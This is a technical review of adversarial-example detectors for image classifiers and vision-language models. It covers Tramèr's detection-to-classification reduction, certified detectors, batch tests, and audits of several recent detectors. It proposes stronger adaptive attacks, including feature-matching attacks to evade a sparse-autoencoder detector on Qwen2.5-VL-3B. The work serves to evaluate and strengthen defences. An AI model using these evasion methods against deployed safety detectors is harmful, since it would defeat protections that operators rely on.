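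### A claim of 90% at 8/255, then and now

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented CIFAR-10 defences. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without external data, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted A immediately. B is harder to judge because its budget is larger but its task looks easier. The theorem shows that a researcher who has B can build A if computing time is ignored, so the two claims deserve the same doubt.

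The record has risen since then. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 that has survived every known attack is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues. The leaderboard doesn't give the 4/255 figure needed for the comparison, but two other networks allow an estimate. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a small network's accuracy at many budgets. It was 84.59% on clean images, 68.88% at 4/255 and 49.12% at 8/255, so 44% of the loss came in the first half of the budget. For the network by Rebuffi and colleagues, the share was about 39%. If the leading network behaves similarly, its accuracy at 4/255 is about 85%. Defence B would still imply a record, but by about five points instead of eleven.

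Amini and colleagues reached a higher figure, 75.28% under AutoAttack, by adding a step to the leading network that replaces any activation close to its average with the average itself. This flattens the function there, so the gradient is zero. RobustBench reports that PGD with BPDA lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without the extra step. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists this network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 75.28%, and all 98 networks it compares date from 2024 or earlier. Detection claims should be judged against the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, since an inflated figure makes the claims look more plausible than they are.

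For some claims the leaderboard is enough:

- **A detector tested at 16/255** can be compared directly with classifiers at 8/255. Anything above about 74% would imply a record.
- **A detector tested at 8/255 with under 74% robust accuracy** raises no suspicion under the theorem. But it is no more robust than a classifier that has the same budget and never rejects anything.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict it from network size and from the amount and quality of training data, and the predictions level off near 90% at 8/255. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get the remaining images right, average human accuracy was 90.46%. Some of the altered images no longer showed their original class, and some clearly showed another one. The human test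 was small, but a detector reported to be more than 90% robust at 16/255 would imply a classifier that does better at 8/255 than both estimates.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper didn't report the robust risk, he used the upper bound described earlier, which is the sum of the FPR, the share of attacks missed and the clean error. He then compared each result with the robust risk of the best known classifier at half the budget. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a more robust classifier than any then known.

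Two of the CIFAR-10 entries, both for $L_\infty$ budgets, ended up in the same place by different routes.

| | Generative classifier with KL test (Li and colleagues, 2019) | Logit changes under noise (Roth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget $\epsilon$ | 26/255 | 8/255 |
| Reported robust accuracy with detection | At least 80% | At least 66% |
| Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in 2022 | 44% (at 13/255) | 79% (at 4/255) |
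| Implied record | Yes, by 36 points | No |
| What later attacks did | Beat classifier and detector on every image at 8/255 | Fooled the classifier every time, with 0% detected |

The theorem gave good reason to distrust the first detector, and feature matching later broke it at less than a third of the budget its developers had used. The second detector passed the check, but logit matching broke it just as completely. So a detector can be useless even if its reported accuracy is modest enough to be believable.

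The attacks covered in earlier sections defeated five more of the 14 detectors, those of Grosse et al., Feinman et al., Hendrycks and Gimpel, Xu et al., and Yu et al., and weakened the one by Yin et al. These attacks didn't always use the same dataset and perturbation budget as Tramèr's comparison. For example, the comparison uses ImageNet results for Xu et al.'s feature squeezing, while He et al. broke it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

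Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but that description fits some detectors better than others. A detector by Miller and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, when the best classifier had 30% at 1.45. The detector by Feinman and colleagues had 43%, against 36% for the best classifier, and the one by Yu and colleagues had only 7%, against 5%. Yu and colleagues had reported catching at least 49% of attacks at an FPR of 20%. Subtracting the FPR from the detection rate gives a lower bound on accuracy of 29%, before subtracting the classifier's own errors. Since the bound can subtract the same image twice, the accuracy their results imply may be higher.

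Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. Some ran adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Until 2022 there was no reference point that would have made the numbers look odd. Tramèr compares the situation to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs for mistaken mathematical proofs: the method seems to yield a much stronger result that its authors never mention. Here the stronger result would be a breakthrough in robust classification, which none of the 14 papers mentioned.

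Newer classifiers change some of these comparisons. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so a network with at most 73.71% at 8/255 has at most that at 13/255. The generative classifier's 80% would therefore still imply a record, as would the 81% at 20/255 that Lee and colleagues reported for another detector. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's 76% at 10/255 would also still imply a record, since the best classifier that Amini and colleagues report has 62.12% at the smaller budget of 4/255. But the 68% at 2/255 for Ma and Liu's ImageNet detector probably no longer stands out. The best network that Amini and colleagues started from has 78.92% clean accuracy and 59.56% at 4/255, which suggests roughly 74% at 1/255. Evaluators should therefore look up the current figures instead of reusing those from 2022.

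### Certified detectors

For a few defences, the robustness figure is backed by a proof. A certificate for an image guarantees that no altered version within the budget gets a wrong label. One way to obtain it is to pass the range of values each pixel could take through the network, layer by layer, and check that the correct class's lowest possible logit exceeds every other class's highest. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For a detector, the certificate guarantees that every altered version within the budget is either labelled correctly or rejected.

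No attack within the certified perturbation size can push accuracy below the certified accuracy unless the proof or its code contains a mistake. The true robust accuracy may be higher, since the proof can fail for an image that no allowed attack can get misclassified. RobustBench lists one certified CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% clean accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy is 32.64% under attack and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures only 0.4 points apart.

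Certified results are a more reliable test of the link between detection and classification, because weak attacks can't inflate them. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues that was evaluated at twice the perturbation budget.

| Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy, classifier | Detector's budget | Certified accuracy, detector |
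|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The figures match to within two points, which supports the idea that, with current methods, detection at a given budget is about as hard as classification at half that budget. The theorem doesn't imply that they should match. Extra computing time helps with certificates, since anyone could in principle certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so it would not have been very surprising if a detector had done much better than certified classifiers.

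Certificates also make the second construction practical. The detector tries to certify the input at $\epsilon/2$ and rejects it if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds for both a clean image and an altered version at most $\epsilon$ away, the midpoint argument shows that the classifier gives them the same label.

Certified classifiers have improved since that comparison. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 41.78% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 69.05% at an $L_2$ budget of 36/255, after adding images from a generative model to the training data. The second construction turns the $L_\infty$ network into a certified detector with 41.78% at 16/255, almost ten points above the detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. It would also reject or mislabel 58% of clean images, so a purpose-built detector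 could still be more useful if it handled more of them correctly. A new certified detector at 16/255 should be compared with the 41.78% rather than the earlier 32%.

The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is still far below the 73.71% that the best uncertified network keeps under attack. If a detector's developers report a very high certified accuracy, that is a reason to check the proof, the budget and the clean accuracy rather than to try a stronger attack.

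### How far an inefficient classifier justifies suspicion

Nobody could run $\tilde f$ exactly. For a detector tested at 8/255, step 2 may have to search every image within 4/255 of the input. Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values can then take up to nine levels, so there are up to about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A developer could reply that we can't conclude anything about practical classifiers from one this slow, and that the detector may be sound even though no fast classifier matches it.

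Tramèr accepts that the theorem doesn't refute any detector. But it does give an explicit way to build a robust classifier from a detector that someone has already trained. This is more surprising than the mere existence of a robust classifier, since human vision is thought to be one. It is still unknown whether unlimited computing time during classification can achieve robustness that current methods can't.

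He argues that it probably can't, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing. For an artificial task with two Gaussian classes, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification has a higher sample complexity than ordinary classification, meaning that it needs more training examples to reach a given error, no matter how much computing the learner uses. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also suggests that data is the limit, since networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images but have difficulty carrying this over to new ones. The construction uses the trained detector as it is and adds only a search, so it needs no extra training data. If a detector's figures are right, its developers have therefore found a way to get far more robustness from the same data.

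Later work weakens one part of this argument. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million image samples, nearly all of them synthetic, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. RobustBench lists the network as using no extra data. The best comparable network in 2021 used 100 million synthetic images and had 66.10% robust accuracy at 8/255. So developers can partly make up for a shortage of real images by using more computation. However, they use it during training, while $\tilde f$ uses it only when classifying. Accuracy also improves slowly as computation increases. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations.

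Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are artificial tasks on which a slow learner can be robust but a fast one provably can't. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, because human vision does it quickly. Many of the detectors he examined are also simple statistical tests on a network's features, and similarly simple ideas for robust classification, such as denoising and compression, have failed. So a detector whose claimed results imply a large improvement over the best robust classifiers is much more likely to have faced a weak attack than to have solved robust classification. Its developers can address this doubt with a stronger evaluation, and they should state what their result implies.

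Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors in the same way, if they hold regardless of computing time. One example is a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy has a high robust risk at some budget $\epsilon$. The theorem then implies that a detector with the same clean accuracy has at least that risk at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper prints $\epsilon/2$ for the detector's budget. That doesn't follow, because a detector that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ implies only a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/4$.)

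The theorem also depends on how distance is measured, since step 2 of the proof uses the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch is a sticker-like region in which the attacker can change pixels freely, and it is usually measured by the size of that region. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't add up to one slightly larger patch, so the inequality fails and the theorem doesn't apply to patch detectors. The proof assumes a deterministic detector, but Tramèr notes that it extends easily to randomised ones, such as those that use random noise.

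### Batches and query histories

The theorem covers detectors that label or reject each image individually. A batch test, such as the one by Grosse and colleagues, instead returns one result for many images.

The proof still works if a whole batch is treated as one long input and the distance between two batches is defined as the largest change to any image in them. But it must then assume that the detector rejects every batch in which the attacker gets even one image mislabelled. Batch tests are designed only to notice when many images have changed, so their results imply nothing about robust classifiers. Access to a batch may also be an advantage. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) combines a reject option with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before settling on a classifier. By applying Tramèr's results to this setting, the paper shows that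 robust learning can need fewer training examples.

The theorem also doesn't cover stateful detectors, because their answer to an image depends on earlier queries. The search in step 2 would send such a detector a long series of near-identical images, which is the pattern it rejects. Clearing the stored queries before each image doesn't help, because the detector then has nothing to compare the image with and accepts it. The system is therefore only as robust as its classifier on a single query.

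A claim about a batch test or a stateful detector is therefore not implausible just because its figures exceed what classifiers achieve. A paper proposing a batch test should include a curve showing how the detection rate falls as the attacker alters a smaller share of the images. Stateful detectors should be evaluated by comparing the system with and without the detector, as described earlier.

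## Auditing published detector evaluations

A reader can apply most of these checks to a published paper without running any code. Eight questions cover the attack, the threshold and the result:

1. What did the attacker know? A white-box claim needs an attacker who has the detector's parameters and threshold as well as the classifier's.
2. What loss did the attack optimise, and does its best value belong to an image that beats both classifier and detector?
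3. How did the evaluator weight the terms? One fixed weight is a guess, while several weights, with the best result kept for each image, are a search.
4. How many steps and random restarts did the attack use, and did doubling them change the result?
5. At what FPR did the evaluator measure detection, and on which clean images?
6. Did anyone try matching the features of clean images, with several guides for each wrong class?
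7. Did the evaluator test the attack itself, for example with the binarization test or on a detector that others have already broken?
8. What robust classifier would the figures imply at half the budget?

A missing answer makes a result uncertain but doesn't show that it is false. A detector may be robust even if its developers tested it with a weak attack, and only a successful attack can show that it isn't. An audit is therefore most useful when it identifies the next experiment to run.

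The table gives the hardest test reported for each of five recent detectors. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) tracks how an image's activations change from layer to layer. The other four date from 2026. *USAD* tests batches of images, *GraphRectify* moves a trained detector from one classifier to another, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network to check the first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* proposes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

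| Detector | Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Attack on the detector | FPR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | None | None | 2% (target) | Caught at least 90% of attacked images |
| Karkar and colleagues | Which features it uses | Direct attack on those features | Below 5% | 14% of detected images became undetected |
| *GraphRectify* | Full | Sum of two losses, both weights 1, up to 100 steps | Not fixed | Average AUC of 0.836 |
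| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Full | Joint objective, 80 or 160 steps | About 5% | On CIFAR-10, 57% passed ($L_\infty$) and 96% passed ($L_2$) |
| *USAD* | Full | Penalty on the test statistic, 5 or 200 steps | 5% | 55% of attacked batches passed |

None of the four 2026 papers reports matching clean features to get past its detector, or running the binarization test.

### Attackers who know little about the detector

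SAEgis uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units in a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. It attaches them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model with public weights. It compares each unit's response to 800 clean and 100 attacked images, and keeps the 256 units whose response rises most on the attacked images. An image's score is the number of those units that are active, averaged over the patches the model divides the image into. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores of 100 clean images. The main version averages the scores from three layers.

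The paper tests the detector in three settings. In the first, the developers chose the units and tested the detector on the same kind of images. In the second, they tested on a different kind, for example choosing units with everyday photographs and testing on medical scans. In the third, they chose units with an older attack and tested on two newer ones. The three-layer version caught at least 90% of attacked images in every setting. The third setting was demanding, since a version that used only the layer feeding the language model caught 35% of one newer attack's images on one dataset.

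However, all of these attacks are oblivious, because they target only the vision-language model. None of them tests an attacker who also tries to avoid activating the 256 units. Secrecy offers little protection, because the model's weights are public and the developers plan to release the autoencoders too. An attacker would still have to guess the 256 units and the threshold, but the developers' tests suggest that ten attacked images, together with the 800 clean ones, are enough to pick a fairly effective set of units.

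An audit should also check the false positive rate, which readers can work out from the precision and recall the paper reports on 100 clean and 100 attacked images. When the developers chose units on medical scans and tested on photographs, the three-layer version had 100% recall and 81.9% precision against one attack. That means about 22 false alarms among the 100 clean images, when the target was 2. The same calculation gives 41 for a single-layer version whose units were chosen on photographs and tested on medical scans.

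A white-box attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B would be the most useful addition. The attacker could take a clean image with the desired content and match the activations it produces in the layer feeding the language model. The attack would also penalise the 256 units at each of the three layers. This penalty should use the strength of the units' activations, because counting active units gives no useful gradient. The earliest layer may be the hardest, as early layers were on CaffeNet.

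Karkar and colleagues attacked their own detector. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, $x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)$. An adversarial image starts near images of one class and ends among those of another, so Karkar and colleagues expected its corrections to look unusual at some block. For each block, the detector records the average squared size of the correction and the cosine of the angle between the correction and a vector of ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the image as clean or adversarial. The standard 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 has 54 blocks, so the forest receives 108 numbers.

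Karkar and colleagues mostly tested attackers who don't know about the detector, but two of their attacks take it into account. In the first, the attacker learns only whether the detector caught an image. In the second, the attacker knows which features the detector uses and attacks it directly. Of the successful adversarial images that the detector had caught, 6.8% became undetected under the first attack and 14% under the second, while still succeeding. Since the detector had caught almost all successful attacks beforehand, the researchers concluded that detection falls to 85% at worst.

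That conclusion depends on the starting rate. If 14% of detected images slip through, 86% of the original rate remains. The paper reports a rate above 95% for attacks the forest had seen in training, which would leave about 82%. For unseen attacks, the rate was above 90% in most cases, which would leave about 77%. These calculations assume that the 14% carries over, which nobody has tested.

The reduction gives no reason to reject the claim. The regularised network has 93.5% clean accuracy. Subtracting 5 points for false alarms and 15 for missed attacks leaves a robust accuracy of at least 73.5%, if the adaptive attacks kept to the paper's usual $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. The reduction then implies a classifier with that accuracy at about 4/255, which is below the 2021 record of 79%. But today's best classifier also reaches about 73.5% at 8/255, without rejecting any inputs.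 It would be surprising if an ordinarily trained network with a forest on 108 numbers matched it.

The most informative follow-up would be a feature-matching attack with full knowledge of the forest. The attacker would pick guides that the forest accepts, then match their 108 numbers and logits together. The forest has no usable gradients, but all 108 numbers do, and matching them is a much looser requirement than matching whole layers. The evaluator should run several guides for each wrong class and report SR@5 over all test images, including those that the original attack failed on.

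### Joint attacks with fixed weights

*GraphRectify* addresses a practical problem. A detector that uses a classifier's activations stops working when the operator replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. The method turns the activations of four layers into four vectors of 128 numbers and trains a detector on the relations between them. For a new classifier, it keeps the old one running and uses its vector $v^s$ to correct the new classifier's vector $v^t$:

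$$\tilde v = v^t + 0.1\,\tanh\big(R(v^t, v^s)\big)$$

Here $R$ is a small trained network. The attacks know about the detector and maximise

$$L_{\text{cls}}(f(x'),y) - \log\big(1+e^{r(x')}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss, $r$ is the detector's logit and both terms have a weight of 1.

The detector did better against attacks with more steps, although more steps should make an attack harder to detect, or at least no easier. Averaged over datasets and networks, its AUC was 0.836 against a single-step attack, 0.874 against 20 steps of PGD and 0.912 against a 100-step attack that adjusts its own step size. All three attacks used cross-entropy loss.

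The objective may explain this. The detector's term approaches zero once the image passes, but cross-entropy keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in its mistake. Suppose one altered image has a cross-entropy of 20 and a detector logit of 5, so the detector rejects it. Another has a cross-entropy of 3, meaning that the true class has a probability of 5%, and a detector logit of −5, so it passes. The objective favors the first, which scores 15 to the second's 3, and a longer search has more time to find images like it. Part of the gap may have a cause other than a flaw in the objective, because a single step probably leaves more images correctly classified, and the detector may be right to give those lower scores. The paper doesn't report how many images fool both the classifier and the detector, which would separate the two explanations.

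A second concern is that the published algorithm for classifying new images "detaches" the old classifier's vectors, meaning that it treats them as constants when computing gradients. Detaching them is sensible in training, where the old classifier must not change. But if the attack code also detaches them, the attacker's gradient omits one of the two routes by which the pixels affect the detector. Although the correction is small, at most 0.1 per number, replacing the old classifier's vectors with zeros lowered the AUC by 0.058. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors carry useful information, but a blocked gradient could produce some of the same difference.

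The right experiment is therefore to run the same attacks with gradients flowing through both classifiers and a cap on the cross-entropy. Under identical attacks, the transferred detector did have a higher average AUC than one trained from scratch on the new classifier (0.877 against 0.840), but the evaluation doesn't show how many attacks either would catch at a usable FPR. At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector was 70.8% accurate. If the test sets were balanced, its TPR was about 42 points above its FPR, which could mean a TPR of 47% at 5% FPR or 72% at 30% FPR. The average AUC also hides weak cases, such as 0.564 on one dataset when the detector had only 1% of the new classifier's data to adapt to.

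The same two researchers did a better evaluation of their verifier, the copy of the classifier that learns to recover the true labels of attacked images. They reported detection rates at fixed FPRs, attacked each competing detector through its own score, checked every image against the budget, and counted only images that fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful attacks within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 passed the verifier, while 98% to 100% passed each of the four competing detectors.

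Those competing results also test the attack. It defeated simple detectors almost completely, and when Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed attacked images from the verifier's training, 99.8% of the attacked images passed. So the attack works when the detector's gradients are useful. It is harder to tell whether the attack finds most of the images that beat the verifier trained on attacked images. Two other $L_\infty$ attacks gave results within half a percentage point of the first, but if all three share an objective, they also share its weaknesses.

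The paper writes out only the objective used to create training images, which moves the classifier towards a target label and the verifier away from the true one. Suppose the attacker wants a cat labelled "truck". If the verifier gives 90% to "dog" and 5% to "truck", it has moved away from "cat" as intended, but the system may still reject the image because the verifier gives "truck" little probability. A better loss would raise the verifier's probability for "truck".

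The attacker doesn't need to raise the verifier's score for the classifier's label very far. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so they disagreed on at least 7.7% of images. The detector rejected only about 5.6% of clean images, so it must accept at least 2% of them even though the verifier scores another label higher.

The most useful addition would be the staged attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on Yin and colleagues' detectors. The verifier's probability for the target label would serve as the detector's score. The published test tried one assigned target per attack and reported no restarts, so trying all nine wrong labels would probably raise the 57%.

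The robustness reported for this detector is plausible. Since at least 96% of the attacks fooled the classifier and 57% of those also passed the detector, the measured robust accuracy is at most about 42%. Adversarially trained classifiers do much better at the same perturbation budget, but the detector has the advantage of leaving the original classifier's predictions on clean images unchanged.

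With an $L_2$ budget of 3.0, 96% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. Much of this gap comes from using the same budget for images of different sizes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of 1.74, well below 3.0. If the STL-10 images kept their original 96 × 96 size, as the verifier's fourfold running time suggests, the same change has a length of 5.2, which exceeds the budget. The 38% is therefore weak evidence that the verifier handles $L_2$ attacks better on some datasets.

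### A batch test under two adaptive attacks

*USAD* compares a batch of queries with a set of clean reference images, but replaces MMD with two statistics that its developers expect to react more strongly to attacks. Both use the classifier's last hidden layer. The first measures how spread out the images' features are. With the Gaussian similarity that the developers use, the spread $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two sets:

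$$\mathrm{VD} = (V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{queries}})^2$$

If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.4 and pairs of attacked images 0.7, the spreads are 0.6 and 0.3, and the statistic is 0.09. The second statistic compares how the features vary when slight noise is added to each image 200 times. A permutation test on the two statistics combined sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

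The main adaptive test uses the unweighted objective described earlier. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the detector flagged 82% of batches of ten attacked images and every batch of 30 or more. But the paper's iterative attacks take only five steps, each a fifth of the budget. A pixel can reach the limit only if all five steps go in the same direction, so an attack cannot correct a wrong step and still use the full budget.

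The component results also suggest a weak search. When the attack targeted the spread statistic alone, that statistic's detection rate on batches of ten fell from 100% to 19%. The noise statistic caught 49% of ordinary PGD batches and 39% of batches made to evade it. Yet the combination caught 82% of batches made to evade it. Combining two tests can help, but the developers could easily check whether the images made against the spread statistic also evade the combination. If they evade it more often than the images made against the combination do, the attack on the combination is too weak.

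An appendix reports a stronger attack, a version of the Carlini-Wagner method with 200 steps and a separate term for evading the detector. Under this attack, the detector flagged 44.8% of batches of 50, compared with all of them in the main test. The average $L_2$ change was only 0.072, about a twelfth of the $L_2$ norm of a 4/255 change to every pixel value. The attack used a single value of $c$, 0.01, whereas Carlini and Wagner search over 20 values. It also set $\kappa$ to 0, which tends to leave images sensitive to noise. A larger $\kappa$ would be an obvious way to weaken the second statistic.

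Readers should therefore quote 44.8% as the detector's result under adaptive attack, and treat it as an upper limit on its result under a stronger attack. Feature matching would be the most informative next test. If each image in the batch matches the last-layer features of a different clean photograph, the batch should have about the same spread as a clean one. Averaging the match over the noise the detector adds would also target the second statistic. Matching every image to the same photograph would fail, because all the features would cluster together.

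*USAD* does include the most important test for a batch detector, which is how detection falls as the share of attacked images shrinks. The developers used ordinary PGD at 8/255 and 100 reference images:

| Share of attacked images | Flagged, batches of 100 | Flagged, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 96% |
| 5% | 27% | 40% |
| 2% | 11% | 11% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% |

When 1% of the images are attacked, the detection rate is barely above the 5% false alarm rate, so an attacker who sends ten altered images among 990 clean ones needs no adaptive attack. The developers show that the evidence depends on $\eta^2 \cdot nm/(n+m)$, where $\eta$ is the share of attacked images, $n$ the number of reference images and $m$ the batch size. Larger batches help only up to a point, because $nm/(n+m)$ stays below $n$ however large $m$ becomes. Matching the 84% in the first row at a share of 1% would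 require raising $nm/(n+m)$ from 50 to about 5,000, for example with 10,000 reference images and batches of 10,000.

The 5% false alarm rate also depends on clean queries resembling the reference images. The developers tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The spread statistic flagged 9.8% of those clean batches and the noise statistic 7.8%. An operator should measure the false alarm rate on real traffic before relying on the nominal 5%. The reduction doesn't apply to batch tests, so it can't be used to check whether these results are plausible.

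### How defences fare when others re-test them

Wider re-evaluations give some idea of how often such gaps matter. Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences they examined, most of which already had adaptive tests. A study presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025 reached a similar result for adversarial patches, a different threat model. Adaptive attacks bypassed many patch defences, though complex or randomised ones held up better. Adaptive testing has also overturned claims for filters that screen language model inputs.

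Complex or randomised defences may do better because they are harder to fool, or only because their gradients are noisy or difficult to compute, which makes them harder to attack. The second explanation has often been the right one for detectors of small perturbations. For example, feature matching got past both Roth and colleagues' randomised detector and Li and colleagues' complex generative classifier.

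Evaluators should examine the attack more closely when the detector is complex. If the detector is randomised, they should report how the result changes as the attack averages over more random draws. If it has many parts, they should check that the attack's gradient reaches all of them. This is still an open question for *GraphRectify*.
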